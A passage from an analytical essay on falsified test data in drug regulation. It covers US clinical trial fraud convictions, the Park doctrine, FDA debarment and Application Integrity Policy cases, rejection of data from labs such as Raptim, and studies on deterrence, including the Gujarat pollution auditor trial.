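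In an earlier case, staff at Unlimited Medical Research invented visits by children with asthma, according to Imperial Valley News' *Medical Doctor and Study Coordinator Sentenced to Prison*. The most recent convictions, in November 2026, concern Pines Care Research Center, also in Florida. Its staff used the identity documents of people who had never enrolled and paid other people to take the medical tests in their names, according to El Cronista's *The patients never existed! Florida medical team convicted in clinical trial scandal* (2026). The measurements may therefore have been real, but they came from people other than those named.

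| Clinic | Person | Conviction | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited Medical Research | Yvelice Villaman Bencosme, doctor and lead investigator | Guilty plea: conspiracy to commit wire fraud | 63 months (2021) |
| | Lisett Raventos, site director and study coordinator | The same | 30 months (2021) |
| AMB Research Center | Miguel Montalvo Villa, owner | Jury: wire fraud, conspiracy, false statement to an FDA investigator | 71 months (2023) |
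| | Ivette Portela Martinez, pharmacy technician | Jury: wire fraud, conspiracy | 46 months (2023) |
| Pines Care Research Center | Jaynier Moya, doctor and co-owner | Jury: wire fraud, conspiracy | Due 9 February 2027 |
| | Two study coordinators | The same | Due 9 February 2027 |
| | A third study coordinator | Jury: conspiracy only | Due 9 February 2027 |

A fifth Pines Care employee pleaded guilty in August 2026 and is due to be sentenced on 15 December.

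A pharmacy technician received almost four years in prison over invoices of $277,920, while prosecutors charged no manager at Ranbaxy, where the agreed gain was about 360 times as large. Some of the clinic defendants were the most senior people in their organisations, but these were small contractors, and an owner who falsifies the forms himself can't claim that subordinates hid the fraud from him.

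The two kinds of case also have different victims. The clinics took money from drug companies for work they had not done, so prosecutors could charge wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years per count, compared with five under section 1001. A drug company that has paid for invented data has a strong reason to help investigators. Ranbaxy's false data benefited the company itself, and the people who held the best evidence stood to lose if it was discovered. Investors can be victims too. BioWorld reports that in January 2026 a court sentenced Nader Pourhassan, former chief executive of the drug developer CytoDyn, to 30 months in prison for deceiving investors.

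### Managers convicted without proof of knowledge

The leading case on the responsible corporate officer doctrine is *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors found rodents in one of its warehouses and wrote to him about it. They found signs of rodents again when they returned a few months later. Park said he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted. A jury convicted him on five misdemeanour counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction.

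Under *Park*, prosecutors must show that a manager's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. He can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. A first offence carries up to a year in prison.

Shaun Thaxter ran Reckitt Benckiser Pharmaceuticals, later renamed Indivior, which sold Suboxone Film, a treatment for opioid addiction. In 2012 the company wanted MassHealth, the Medicaid programme in Massachusetts, to pay for the film. An employee gave MassHealth misleading figures comparing how often young children accidentally took the film and similar tablets. These figures legally counted as part of the drug's labelling, so the company had sold a misbranded drug.

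Thaxter pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in June 2020. He admitted that he was a responsible executive who had failed to prevent the false information from reaching MassHealth and to correct it promptly. He did not admit knowing about it at the time. The court sentenced him to six months in federal prison, and FDA later barred him for five years from working for drug companies.

Thaxter argued that the ban punished him without fault. He said that the employee did not report to him directly and that he had ordered a correction when he learned of the false figures in 2015. FDA's *Shaun Thaxter; Denial of Hearing; Final Debarment Order* (2023) rejects this argument. The agency pointed out that he had already admitted failing to correct the figures promptly, and that he acted only after an investigation had begun. It also quoted *Park*, in which the Supreme Court required "the highest standard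 of foresight and vigilance" from people who choose to run such businesses.

The argument for strict liability is that it gives managers a reason to check the test data. A manager is safer not reading the data if prosecutors have to prove what he knew, but strict liability removes that protection because they only have to prove he had authority. Strict liability also makes his conviction more likely. If the manager with the $2 million bonus in the earlier example were certain to be convicted whenever the authorities caught the company, the penalty needed to deter him would fall from $100 million to $20 million. For some executives, a few months in prison might be as bad as losing $20 million, but probably not for all.

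The objection is that prison should be for people who have done something wrong. A chief executive can't check every chart that employees send out, and a careful one may be convicted for the same lapse as a careless one. The condemnation that Arlen and Kornhauser rely on as a deterrent also loses some of its force if courts can convict blameless people. The defence of being powerless to prevent a violation doesn't protect every blameless manager, because some may have been able to stop the violation but had no reason to suspect it.

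Thaxter is not a clear example of a blameless manager, since he admitted that he failed to prevent the false data and was slow to correct it. A negligence rule, which would punish only managers who failed to make reasonable checks, would keep much of the incentive to check and avoid most of the unfairness of punishing blameless managers. Prosecutors would have to prove what a reasonable manager would have checked, which may be difficult but is still easier than proving what the accused manager knew.

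The doctrine applies to violations of food and drug law, not to violations of section 1001. Prosecutors could in principle have used it against managers at Ranbaxy, because selling adulterated drugs and failing to report test failures violate that law. Prosecutors would have to prove little, but they rarely use the doctrine, so managers who know this have less reason to worry about it.

### Manipulated data that brought no penalty

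The FDA sometimes leaves a drug on sale after finding that its data are unreliable. In 2010, FDA agents visited the Houston office of the contract research company Cetero Research after a former employee alleged that staff had manipulated test data. In 2011, the FDA announced that several years of Cetero's studies were potentially worthless. When Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* appeared, the agency had neither withdrawn nor named any of the drugs that relied on those studies.

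Zolgensma, a gene therapy for young children with a severe muscle-wasting disease, is a clearer case of manipulation without a penalty. FDA approved it in May 2019. About a month later the maker, a Novartis subsidiary called AveXis, told the agency that the application contained manipulated data from tests on mice. FDA said the company had known this before the approval. The agency kept the drug on the market because the manipulated data were a small part of the application and the results in human patients still supported its use. FDA warned of possible civil or criminal penalties, but in March 2020 it closed its inspection without further action.

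FDA's reasons justify keeping an effective treatment available to sick children. They don't explain why nobody should be penalized, because a false statement can be material even if the regulator would have made the same decision without it. If companies expect to escape punishment whenever their drug works, a company that is confident in its product has little to lose by falsifying data. The case for leniency is that AveXis reported the manipulation itself, and a heavy fine might have discouraged other companies from coming forward. But AveXis reported it only after the drug was approved, so any reduction in its penalty should have been smaller than for a company that came forward while FDA was still deciding.

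## Debarment and refusal of data in drug regulation

After the generic drug scandal, Congress let FDA debar convicted offenders. FDA also adopted its own policy for companies that had lied to it, under which it stops reviewing a company's applications until the company shows that its data are reliable. By late 2025, FDA had imposed 150 debarments for crimes connected with drug applications, none of them on a company. It has relied on its own policy against companies, which doesn't require a conviction.

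### What the 1992 Act provides

The U.S. Congress passed the *Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992* in April, and the president signed it on 13 May. Its rules for individuals cover every kind of drug, but its rules for firms apply only to crimes involving an abbreviated application, the shorter form that a maker files for a generic drug.

| | Individual | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory debarment | Federal felony connected with the development, approval or regulation of any drug | Federal felony connected with the development or approval of a generic application |
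| Length | Permanent | 1 to 10 years; permanent after a second offence within 10 years |
| Permissive debarment | Lesser drug-related convictions, other crimes of dishonesty, and some conduct without a conviction | Lesser convictions, and conspiracies, connected with a generic application |
| Length | Up to 5 years | Up to 5 years |
| Effect | No work of any kind for a company with an approved or pending drug application | No generic applications, and no helping others with theirs |

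If a court convicts a brand-name drug company and one of its chemists of a federal felony for falsifying a trial, FDA must bar the chemist from the drug industry for life but cannot debar the company, because its application was not for a generic drug.

For permissive debarment, FDA weighs how serious the offence was, what part management played, and what the offender did to limit the harm. Separate debarment periods can run one after another, which presumably explains why FDA's lists include permissive debarments of 20 and 25 years.

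FDA can debar some individuals who have not been convicted of a crime. One category covers people who materially took part in someone else's crime, if FDA also finds a pattern of conduct that makes future violations likely. This could in principle include a manager who was not charged when his company pleaded guilty to a felony over a generic drug application. Another category covers senior managers who knew of a colleague's felony, or avoided knowing, and failed to report it or take other effective action. FDA can debar these managers only after a court has convicted the colleague and FDA has debarred him.

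FDA must begin debarment proceedings within five years of the conviction. It sends a notice proposing debarment and offers a hearing on any disputed facts. A guilty plea counts as a conviction as soon as a court accepts it, and appealing the conviction does not stop the process. The criminal case has usually settled the facts by then, so there is often no factual dispute left for a hearing. On its current debarment list, FDA marks more than 20 people whose hearing requests it denied. A debarred person can ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

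A permanent bar can end early for someone who substantially helps investigators. FDA's list of expired debarments includes nine such special terminations, one of them 28 years after the bar began. A firm could obtain similar relief if its board and senior managers had neither authorised the offence nor recklessly tolerated it, and if it had removed everyone involved, disclosed the wrongdoing promptly and cooperated fully.

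Employers do much of the enforcement of debarment. Every drug applicant must certify that it did not and will not use a debarred person's services in connection with the application. Generic applicants must also list relevant convictions from the previous five years. A company that knowingly employs a debarred person can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, and a debarred person who takes such work can be fined up to $250,000. These amounts were set in 1992. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth, so a company that doesn't check the list of debarred people risks a fine. The same maximums apply to knowingly making false statements in generic applications. FDA can impose these penalties after its own hearing, without a criminal trial.

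### The record against individuals

Lachman Consultants (2025) counted 150 debarments for activities related to drug applications by November 2025, and another 59 for other offences. Thirteen of them dated from 2024 and 2025.

FDA was slow to use its debarment power. *FDA's Faulty Safeguards Against Corruption* (2008), a report by the Republican minority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, covers the power's first 15 years. FDA had debarred 71 people, 32 of them from the original generic drug scandal, and had used its permissive powers only nine times. In the 21 cases since 2000, an average of 38 months passed between the conviction and FDA's notice.

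The staff contrasted this delay of more than three years with an average of eight months at the Federal Communications Commission. The comparison is unfair because the FDA delay ran from conviction to notice, while the FCC's eight months ran from notice to debarment. The staff were also writing for a congressman who wanted to cut FDA's budget when it failed to enforce the law. But more than three years is still a long delay, and a convicted researcher can legally keep working for drug companies during that time.

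Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor who enrolled more than 400 patients in a trial of the antibiotic Ketek, pleaded guilty to mail fraud in October 2003. FDA did not begin debarment proceedings until 2007, when she had been in prison for almost three years, and it debarred her in September 2008. In another case, FDA sent its notice to the wrong address, missed the five-year deadline and had to withdraw the proposal. The staff suspected that the long deadline encouraged FDA to put cases off.

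FDA has since become faster at debarring people. In 2009 it debarred several people whose cases the staff had complained about, including Mary Sawaya, who had given FDA false medical licences, and Wallace Gonsalves, a doctor who had diluted vaccines. Since the report, FDA has debarred about 4.5 people a year, compared with 2.5 a year in the five years before. It debarred the owner and the pharmacy technician of AMB Research Center in November 2024, the year after their sentencing.

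FDA also has to enforce debarments against people who ignore them. In 1996 it permanently debarred John Copanos, the owner of two drug companies. The following year, the president of another firm, Consolidated Pharmaceutical Group, told a court that Copanos was no longer associated with it. Three years later, investigators found that Copanos was still heavily involved in running the firm, and the president was convicted of making false statements. A company's certificate that it uses no debarred people has the same weakness as the test reports it is meant to protect, because FDA depends on the company to tell the truth.

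### Why FDA has debarred no firm

FDA's list of current debarments for drug applications included no firms in February 2026, and its list of expired debarments included none in November 2026.

The narrow wording of the Act explains much of this. It does not cover brand-name companies' own applications or firms that commit crimes after a generic drug is approved, and it generally does not cover medical devices. SMLX Technologies, for example, submitted altered data for an HIV test, and courts convicted the company and two of its officers of felonies, but FDA could not debar any of them. For firms, the permissive debarment rules still apply only to generic drug applications, according to the current text reproduced by CustomsMobile.

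Some firms qualified for debarment, including Copley Pharmaceutical, which changed how it made four generic drugs without telling FDA and hid the changes by falsifying applications and manufacturing records. In 1997 it pleaded guilty to conspiracy and agreed to pay $10.65 million. FDA never proposed to debar the company, but the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the US military, proposed to exclude it from government contracts. The agency used that threat to obtain an agreement on the accuracy of Copley's data.

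Plea bargaining may have protected some companies from debarment, which depends on the crimes they admit. The Act lists conspiracy as a ground for permissive debarment, so FDA may not have to debar a company that pleads guilty only to conspiracy. At least two of Ranbaxy's seven felony counts concerned drugs that had failed tests after going on sale, which the rules for debarring firms do not cover. A competent defence lawyer would certainly consider choosing counts to avoid debarment, but it is only a guess that lawyers did so in these cases.

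Fear of drug shortages is a weaker explanation. Debarment stops a firm from filing new generic applications but leaves its existing drugs on the market. The harm to patients would come later, through less competition and higher prices. Congress worried more about supply when it gave FDA a separate power to suspend distribution of a firm's generic drugs during some fraud investigations. It required FDA to exempt any drug that patients could not otherwise get in sufficient quantities.

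FDA may also have thought debarment excessive because a ban of several years could ruin a company that depends on launching new generics. In 2000, FDA told Congress that it had not debarred Flavine, a broker convicted over counterfeit drug ingredients, partly because it considered the criminal penalties appropriate and a significant deterrent. The congressional staff replied that debarment is meant to protect the approval process from future misconduct, whatever punishment a court has imposed.

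The most convincing explanation for why FDA did not debar in cases that the Act did cover is that it had an easier alternative. The staff criticised FDA for not debarring Biochimica Opos, an ingredient maker that pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2001 after giving FDA false information. But FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* shows that the company was under that policy until March 2005, so FDA had restricted it without using the 1992 Act.

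### Stopping review without a conviction

FDA adopted the Application Integrity Policy in 1991, after finding that eleven generic drug companies had falsified data. The policy, set out in FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), covers devices, biological products and food additives as well as drugs.

FDA's Application Integrity Policy applies when a company's wrongful act, such as a bribe or an untrue statement of a material fact, raises a significant question about the reliability of its data. FDA investigates how far the problem extends and normally defers scientific review of the affected applications until it finishes. If it finds that fraud has made the data in an application unreliable, it ordinarily rejects the application or moves to withdraw an existing approval. To seek approval again, the company must file a new application, not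 just submit better data for the old one. It must also identify what was false in the old application and have its chief executive or another top official certify that the new one is truthful.

To get out from under the policy, a company ordinarily has to:

- cooperate with federal investigations;
- identify everyone who was or may have been involved, and remove them from any real authority over matters that FDA regulates;
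- pay outside consultants to review its applications, and give FDA their reports at the same time as it receives them;
- commit itself in writing to a plan for preventing further fraud, usually in an agreement signed by its chief executive;
- pass a new inspection.

The second condition imposes a personal penalty without a trial, though the company carries it out. An employee who loses his position this way may still find a job at another company, unless FDA debars him.

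FDA applied the policy to Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib on 24 February 2009, three years after inspecting it and more than four years before the company pleaded guilty. The 2012 consent decree matches the written commitment that FDA asks for under the policy. The factory was still on the list in August 2026, more than 17 years after FDA applied the policy, whereas a first debarment could have lasted at most ten years.

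The restriction lasted a long time but covered only one factory, which is why Ranbaxy could keep its exclusive right to generic Lipitor. The policy would have let FDA question all of the company's submissions if the evidence justified it. Confining the restriction to one site avoided punishing Ranbaxy for applications that might have been free of fraud, but it also made the restriction much less costly to the company.

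Other companies' time on the list has varied widely. Diagnostic Products Corporation spent 18 months on it, PLUS Orthopedics almost three and a half years, and Hill Dermaceuticals ten years. Of the eleven firms listed in August 2026, six made devices, so FDA could not have debarred them under the 1992 Act. Five of the eleven had gone out of business, though the list doesn't show whether the policy contributed to their closure.

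### Rejecting a laboratory's data

If an outside laboratory falsifies its tests of a generic drug, FDA can refuse to accept the laboratory's studies from any company. *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (Ren, 2026), a presentation by an FDA official, lists six laboratories named in notices of such refusals between 2011 and 2025. As of September 2026, the latest was Raptim Research in India, according to FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity*.

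Raptim tested skin products by measuring how much of a drug passed through donated human skin over time. It divided each donor's skin into 20 pieces and recorded a curve for each. FDA (2025) compared two studies Raptim had carried out about a month apart for different companies, and found nearly identical curves from supposedly different donors. Most points on the matching curves differed by less than 20%, Raptim's own limit for accepting a repeat measurement of the same sample. Yet results from a single donor's skin varied widely, as expected. FDA suspected that Raptim had reused samples whose results it already knew and recorded them under other donors' names.

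Raptim denied this, saying that well-controlled tests could produce similar curves. An outside auditor it had hired found no evidence that it had reused samples. Raptim also recalculated one study without 14 curves it agreed were similar, and the drug still passed. FDA replied that a laboratory was unlikely to record its own falsification, and that leaving out suspicious data did not explain where the data came from. FDA concluded that Raptim had created falsified data and caused companies to submit them, but no court has reviewed that conclusion.

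FDA had last inspected Raptim in April 2023. It told the company of its suspicions in August 2024 and rejected the laboratory studies in March 2025. FDA's *Certain studies conducted by Raptim Research Pvt. Ltd. are unacceptable* (2025) gave companies with approved drugs 30 days to say whether they would repeat the studies elsewhere within a year or give up their approvals.

The drugs stayed on the market in the meantime, but FDA downgraded certain generics to a "BX" rating, meaning pharmacists should not automatically substitute them for the brand-name drug. Generics usually depend on this substitution for sales, so the downgrade hurts the company without depriving patients of the drug. FDA also checked that supplies were adequate.

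FDA was more cautious about Raptim's studies in human volunteers and decided to examine them case by case rather than reject them all. It had found that the laboratory sometimes rejected valid measurements and repeated them, which could allow it to keep testing until it got the result it wanted. As with the carmaker's laboratory that reported only six of ten runs, it was unclear whether this was a legitimate method or manipulation. Companies could submit a new analysis or a new study.

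European regulators are more willing to take drugs off the market. After inspectors found critical problems at another Indian laboratory, Synapse Labs, in July 2023, the European Medicines Agency reviewed more than 400 medicines. *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs* reports that the agency's expert committee recommended suspending many of them, but not those with enough other evidence. In an earlier case, described in Bionity's *GVK Biosciences*, the agency let countries keep medicines on the market if patients could not do without them, and gave the makers 12 months to supply new data.

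### The cost to companies that did not lie

Rejecting a laboratory's work can affect many companies at once. After FDA rejected studies by two laboratories in 2021, it downgraded between 100 and 200 generic applications, according to Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data*. Some owners of those applications may not have known that anything was wrong.

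FDA has found the same problem with medical devices, and has acted against two Chinese testing firms, Mid-Link and SDWH, over copied or otherwise invalid data. Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026) reports that in June 2026 FDA warned of an increase in unreliable data from outside laboratories, which had left it unable to authorise some devices. FDA expects manufacturers to verify every result themselves. The law firm Hogan Lovells objects, in *Device makers must verify third-party lab data, FDA warns*, that skilled laboratory staff can make false data very hard to detect. It adds that the Application Integrity Policy assumes the applicant knew about the falsification or was careless, which may not be true when an outside laboratory is responsible.

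Making applicants bear the cost still has a practical justification. They choose the laboratory, and the risk of having to repeat a study gives them a reason to avoid laboratories that are suspiciously cheap or always report favorable results. The argument is weaker where even a careful applicant could not have discovered the fraud.

### How these remedies compare with prosecution

| | What the authorities must show | Time taken in an example | Main cost |
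|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | A crime, beyond reasonable doubt | Ranbaxy: 7 years 3 months from inspection to plea | $500 million, including civil settlements |
| Debarment of an individual | Usually a conviction | 38 months on average from conviction to notice, in cases from 2000 to early 2008 | The person's career in the industry |
| Application Integrity Policy | A wrongful act that raises serious doubt about data | Ranbaxy: 3 years from inspection to restriction | No new approvals based on the affected data |
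| Rejection of a laboratory's data | That FDA cannot rely on the data | Raptim: 23 months from last inspection to rejection | Lost business for the laboratory, new studies for its customers |

The main advantage of refusing data is the lower burden of proof. An applicant has to show that its drug meets the standard, so unresolved doubt counts against it rather than protecting it as it would in a criminal trial. Prosecutors who charged the carmaker's laboratory over its four missing runs might have to prove that no reasonable reading of the procedure allowed it to leave them out. A regulator that can refuse data only has to say that it won't accept the average until it has seen all ten runs.

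The lower burden also makes mistakes more likely, and a mistaken rejection can be very expensive. Semler Research, an Indian laboratory whose studies FDA rejected in 2016, sued the agency for about $50 million. According to Citeline's *The Case Of The Suspect Spreadsheet*, Semler alleged that it had never submitted false data and that FDA had relied on a spreadsheet created by a rogue employee. A laboratory can lose most of its customers as soon as FDA publishes a notice, long before any court considers whether FDA was right.

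Refusing data does little to punish the person who falsified them. The laboratory loses business and its customers pay for new studies, but an analyst who relabelled samples can look for work elsewhere. FDA can usually debar the analyst only after a criminal conviction, which is difficult to obtain if the analyst works in a country where prosecutors cannot easily reach him.

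## Experiments on personal sanctions, corporate sanctions and honest reporting

Experimenters can vary a penalty and compare how people respond, whereas the court cases can't show how managers at Volkswagen or Ranbaxy would have behaved under different penalties. But experimenters can't threaten anyone with prison, and most have asked managers to imagine a tempting situation or given students small sums of money to divide. The strongest evidence on honest reporting comes from a field trial in India that changed how factories' pollution auditors were chosen, paid and checked. The trial reduced false reports by about 80% without any new fine or prison term.

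### What managers say they would do

In a scenario study, respondents read a short story in which a manager breaks a rule, then say how likely they would be to do the same. The researchers randomly vary details, such as the company's finances or whether a superior asked the manager to break the rule.

In 1996 Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson used this approach to study four corporate offences, including price-fixing and bribery. They asked respondents what good and bad consequences they expected from the act, for themselves and for the company, and how wrong they thought it was. Respondents with strong moral objections refused almost regardless of the consequences. Among those with weaker objections, threats of legal punishment and of other people's disapproval both reduced willingness to offend.

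This finding fits the version of Becker's condition that includes guilt and shame. It isn't an argument against penalties, because the people with fewer scruples did respond to threats, and they are presumably the most likely to falsify a test.

Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues later applied the method to environmental violations in *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* (2013). They surveyed 161 people, most of whom were routinely involved in environmental decisions at work. Seventy worked for two large manufacturers, one in steel and one in pulp and paper. The rest came from a commercial list of environmental decision-makers, mostly at much smaller organisations. In one story the manager ignored an EPA order, and in the other he released a toxic substance into a waterway at 200% above the permitted level.

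Respondents rated their chance of doing the same from 0 to 10. They chose zero in 58% of answers about the EPA order and 82% of answers about the toxic release. They were less willing to offend if they thought arrest or a personal lawsuit was likely and would cause them serious problems. They were also less willing if they expected people at work to find out and thought they would lose respect, their job or future jobs as a result. These informal consequences had a somewhat stronger correlation with willingness than the legal ones (−0.39 against −0.28), but Simpson and colleagues concluded that both mattered.

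Among the manufacturers' staff, mostly middle managers, those who feared legal punishment were less willing to offend. In the other group, mostly executives, willingness to offend depended instead on informal sanctions.

These results do not show that personal liability deters better than a corporate fine, because the researchers' measure of legal risk covered only arrest and personal lawsuits, not a fine on the company. In earlier surveys that they review, managers expected legal sanctions to be especially severe when aimed at individuals. In one of those surveys, managers were less willing to offend when their own reputation or the company's was at risk, and legal risks had less effect than either reputational risk.

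The 2013 survey was also a poor test of moral beliefs. It asked whether people should obey the law only so long as it agrees with what they think is right, and someone who thinks pollution is deeply wrong could easily say yes. Respondents who agreed were slightly more willing to offend, but the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors.

*Why Managers Fail to do the Right Thing* (Smith, Simpson and Huang, 2007) found that the threat of legal action had no direct effect on the likelihood of misconduct. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Do Stronger Laws Prevent Corporate Crime?*, the researchers surveyed 78 managers and business students about price-fixing, pollution and bribery, and told them the legal consequences in each case. The threat of punishment had an indirect effect by changing what respondents expected to result from the act.

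### Why stated intentions are weak evidence

People may not do what they say they would, and they have an obvious reason to give respectable answers about dumping toxins. Simpson and colleagues cite research showing a reasonable correlation between stated intentions and behaviour, but acknowledge that the question is unsettled. Their respondents also had time to reflect and nothing to gain, unlike an engineer whose product launches in three weeks and whose manager is waiting for the test results.

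The researchers contacted 48 manufacturers and got data from two. About 12% of the people they reached through the commercial list logged in to the survey. Companies with something to hide may have been less likely to let their staff answer, although one of the two participants had an ordinary compliance record.

The findings on legal risk have a more basic problem. The researchers asked respondents to estimate how likely arrest was and how bad it would be, rather than varying the legal penalties at random. Someone who would never poison a river may also assume that anyone who does will go to jail, even though fear of jail isn't what restrains him. Respondents who thought an act more dangerous to life expected heavier legal consequences (a correlation of 0.49). The researchers adjusted for perceived danger but could not adjust for every belief of this kind.

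The researchers randomly varied how the company in the story had treated other managers caught doing something similar. Respondents were slightly less willing to offend when the company had reprimanded those managers, but not when it had fired them. A reprimand seems unlikely to deter better than dismissal, so this result may be due to chance.

*Corporate Crime Deterrence and Corporate Control Policies* reports interviews in which managers generally did not consider deterrence when making ethical choices at work. They thought of legal penalties for embezzlement, bribery and theft by employees, but not for corporate offences. This is close to Arlen and Kornhauser's view that people usually make such decisions intuitively. A questionnaire that asks about the risk of arrest may therefore prompt managers to think about punishment when they otherwise would not, making the law seem more influential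 than it is in their everyday decisions.

### Fining one person or two

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems by paying people according to their choices. *The Effect of Sanction Target on Managers' Compliance with Regulations* (Huo and Sooy, undated, written in 2021 or later) compares a fine on a manager alone with a fine on the manager and an innocent coworker. The 369 participants were students at a Canadian university, with an average age of 19.5. They played in groups of three as a manager, a coworker and an investor.

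The manager and coworker first worked together on a quiz, to create some loyalty between them. The manager then decided what to do with a profit of 5 Canadian dollars (converted here from the experiment's own currency). The rules said that all of it belonged to the investor, but the experimenters punished only managers who handed over less than 80%. The manager had three options:

- give the investor all $5 and gain nothing;
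- give the investor $4 and gain 75 cents, with no risk of a fine;
- keep everything and gain $3.75, with a 50% chance of an audit and a fine of $2 or $5.

The manager lost a quarter of any money kept, so keeping $5 brought only $3.75. Even with the larger fine, keeping everything gained the manager $1.25 on average, more than either other choice. The manager's fine was the same whether or not the coworker was also fined.

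| Manager's choice | Fine on manager only (68 managers) | Fine on manager and coworker (55 managers) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the investor everything | 24% | 9% |
| Gave 80%, just enough to avoid a fine | 47% | 71% |
| Gave nothing | 29% | 20% |

Threatening to fine the coworker too moved managers towards the bare minimum. Huo and Sooy think the threat gave managers an excuse, because a manager who kept $1 could tell himself he was protecting a colleague. Managers' answers to a later questionnaire support this. When only the manager faced a fine, concern for the investor helped predict which option he chose, but when the coworker faced one too, concern for the coworker helped predict it instead.

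Huo and Sooy regard this as a decline in the quality of compliance, but the investors did no worse. When both people faced a fine, fewer managers kept everything, so investors received 66% of the profit on average, compared with 61% when only the manager faced a fine. The experiment had so few managers that this difference may be due to chance.

The closest equivalent in test reporting is a laboratory that leaves out its failing runs because no rule clearly forbids it. If the finding carries over, penalties that hurt colleagues might encourage staff to stay just within the wording of a rule rather than report candidly. That is a large extrapolation from a game with a maximum fine of $5, in which managers took money but did not have to lie about a test. The experiment also can't show what happens when a company pays and the guilty manager doesn't, since the manager always faced the same fine.

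Huo and Sooy's most useful result may be the one that bears on the scenario studies. They asked the coworkers and investors what they would have done as managers. Somewhat more of them said they would give the investor everything when the coworker also faced a fine, the opposite of how the actual managers responded. Their assigned roles may have influenced their answers. Even so, hypothetical choices would have been a poor guide to how the game's actual managers responded to this penalty.

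### Judging a person and a company for the same act

Penalties also depend on the people who impose them. In *Responses to Corporate Versus Individual Wrongdoing*, Hans and Ermann (1989) tested whether people judge a company more harshly than an individual for identical conduct. They gave 201 American sociology students a story about five workers who felt dizzy while clearing debris from a lot. The workers complained, but their employer told them to carry on. The lot turned out to contain a toxic substance, and all five suffered some permanent lung damage. The employer was "Mr. Jones" for half the students and "the Jones Corporation" for the other half.

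Students awarded the workers an average of $247,610 against the corporation and $151,584 against Mr. Jones. Most of the gap came from awards for pain and suffering, which were more than twice as high against the corporation. Students also thought the corporation was more reckless, more morally wrong and more likely to be guilty of criminal negligence.

Students' awards against the corporation depended mainly on how reckless they thought it had been. They also assumed that it was richer, but those who thought it had more money did not award more against it. Hans and Ermann suggest that people hold companies to a higher standard, perhaps because they expect an organisation to foresee more.

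This is limited evidence about deterrence, because the students were judging an offence, not tempted to commit one. Harsher juries might increase the penalty a company expects (F in Becker's condition). But the students thought Mr. Jones was slightly less likely than the corporation to repeat the offence, and saw no clear difference in the effect on others who heard about the case. These are guesses by people with no experience of running a business.

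The comparison also leaves out the person who matters most here, the manager who falsifies a test. Mr. Jones acted for himself, but such a manager usually works for a company that benefits. The experiment doesn't show how people would divide the blame between manager and company. If they mainly blamed the company, the manager might escape some of the condemnation that is supposed to deter him.

### The Gujarat auditor trial

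In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. Every factory chose and paid its own auditor until Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, in a trial reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

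The old system already had severe penalties on paper. The regulator could strip an auditor of its certificate for a false report and void its reports for other factories. It could also close a factory that exceeded the limits. But an auditor that reported too many violations would lose customers, and the regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples properly cost around 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

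The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues put about half of them, chosen at random, under the new rules:

- **Assignment.** The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, so a factory could not shop for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
- **Central payment.** A common fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
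- **Repeat measurements.** Engineers from independent colleges returned to a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks, and took the same readings at the same places. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings would be repeated.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average remained 45,000.

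The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the repeat reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, then dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the repeat readings normally varied. For example, if an auditor reports 95 for a pollutant, the engineers find 125, and the standard deviation is 60, the score is (95 − 125) / 60, or −0.5. The researchers averaged the scores for water and air separately, then averaged the two results. Random errors would largely cancel out, so a habit of reporting low numbers would show up as a negative average.

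To learn how honest auditors were under the old rules, they also sent engineers unannounced to a sample of the other factories near the end of the second year. They did not pass the engineers' readings to the regulator or use them to set anyone's pay.

### What happened to false reports and pollution

Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, presumably because much lower ones would have looked suspicious. Under the new rules, that share fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6%.

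In terms of the earlier Bayes calculation, a passing result under the old rules had at least a 29% chance of being false. False passes made up 29% of all readings, so their share of passing results was higher if auditors reported any failures.

Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and these firms reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. This is strong evidence that the old arrangement, rather than the auditors' character, caused much of the dishonesty.

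Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations when the researchers measured pollution directly about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest factories reduced pollution the most, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit. Those penalties already existed, but they became more of a threat once the regulator could expect accurate readings.

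### Why this was not a test of prison or fines

In Becker's terms, the trial's use of random assignment and central payment removed most of what an auditor gained from lying, since a lenient auditor no longer won more business from the factory. Repeat measurements raised the chance of being caught. The explicit penalty was small by comparison. An auditor in the least accurate quarter earned 17,500 rupees (roughly $350) less per audit than one in the most accurate half, and no auditor faced a new fine or prison term.

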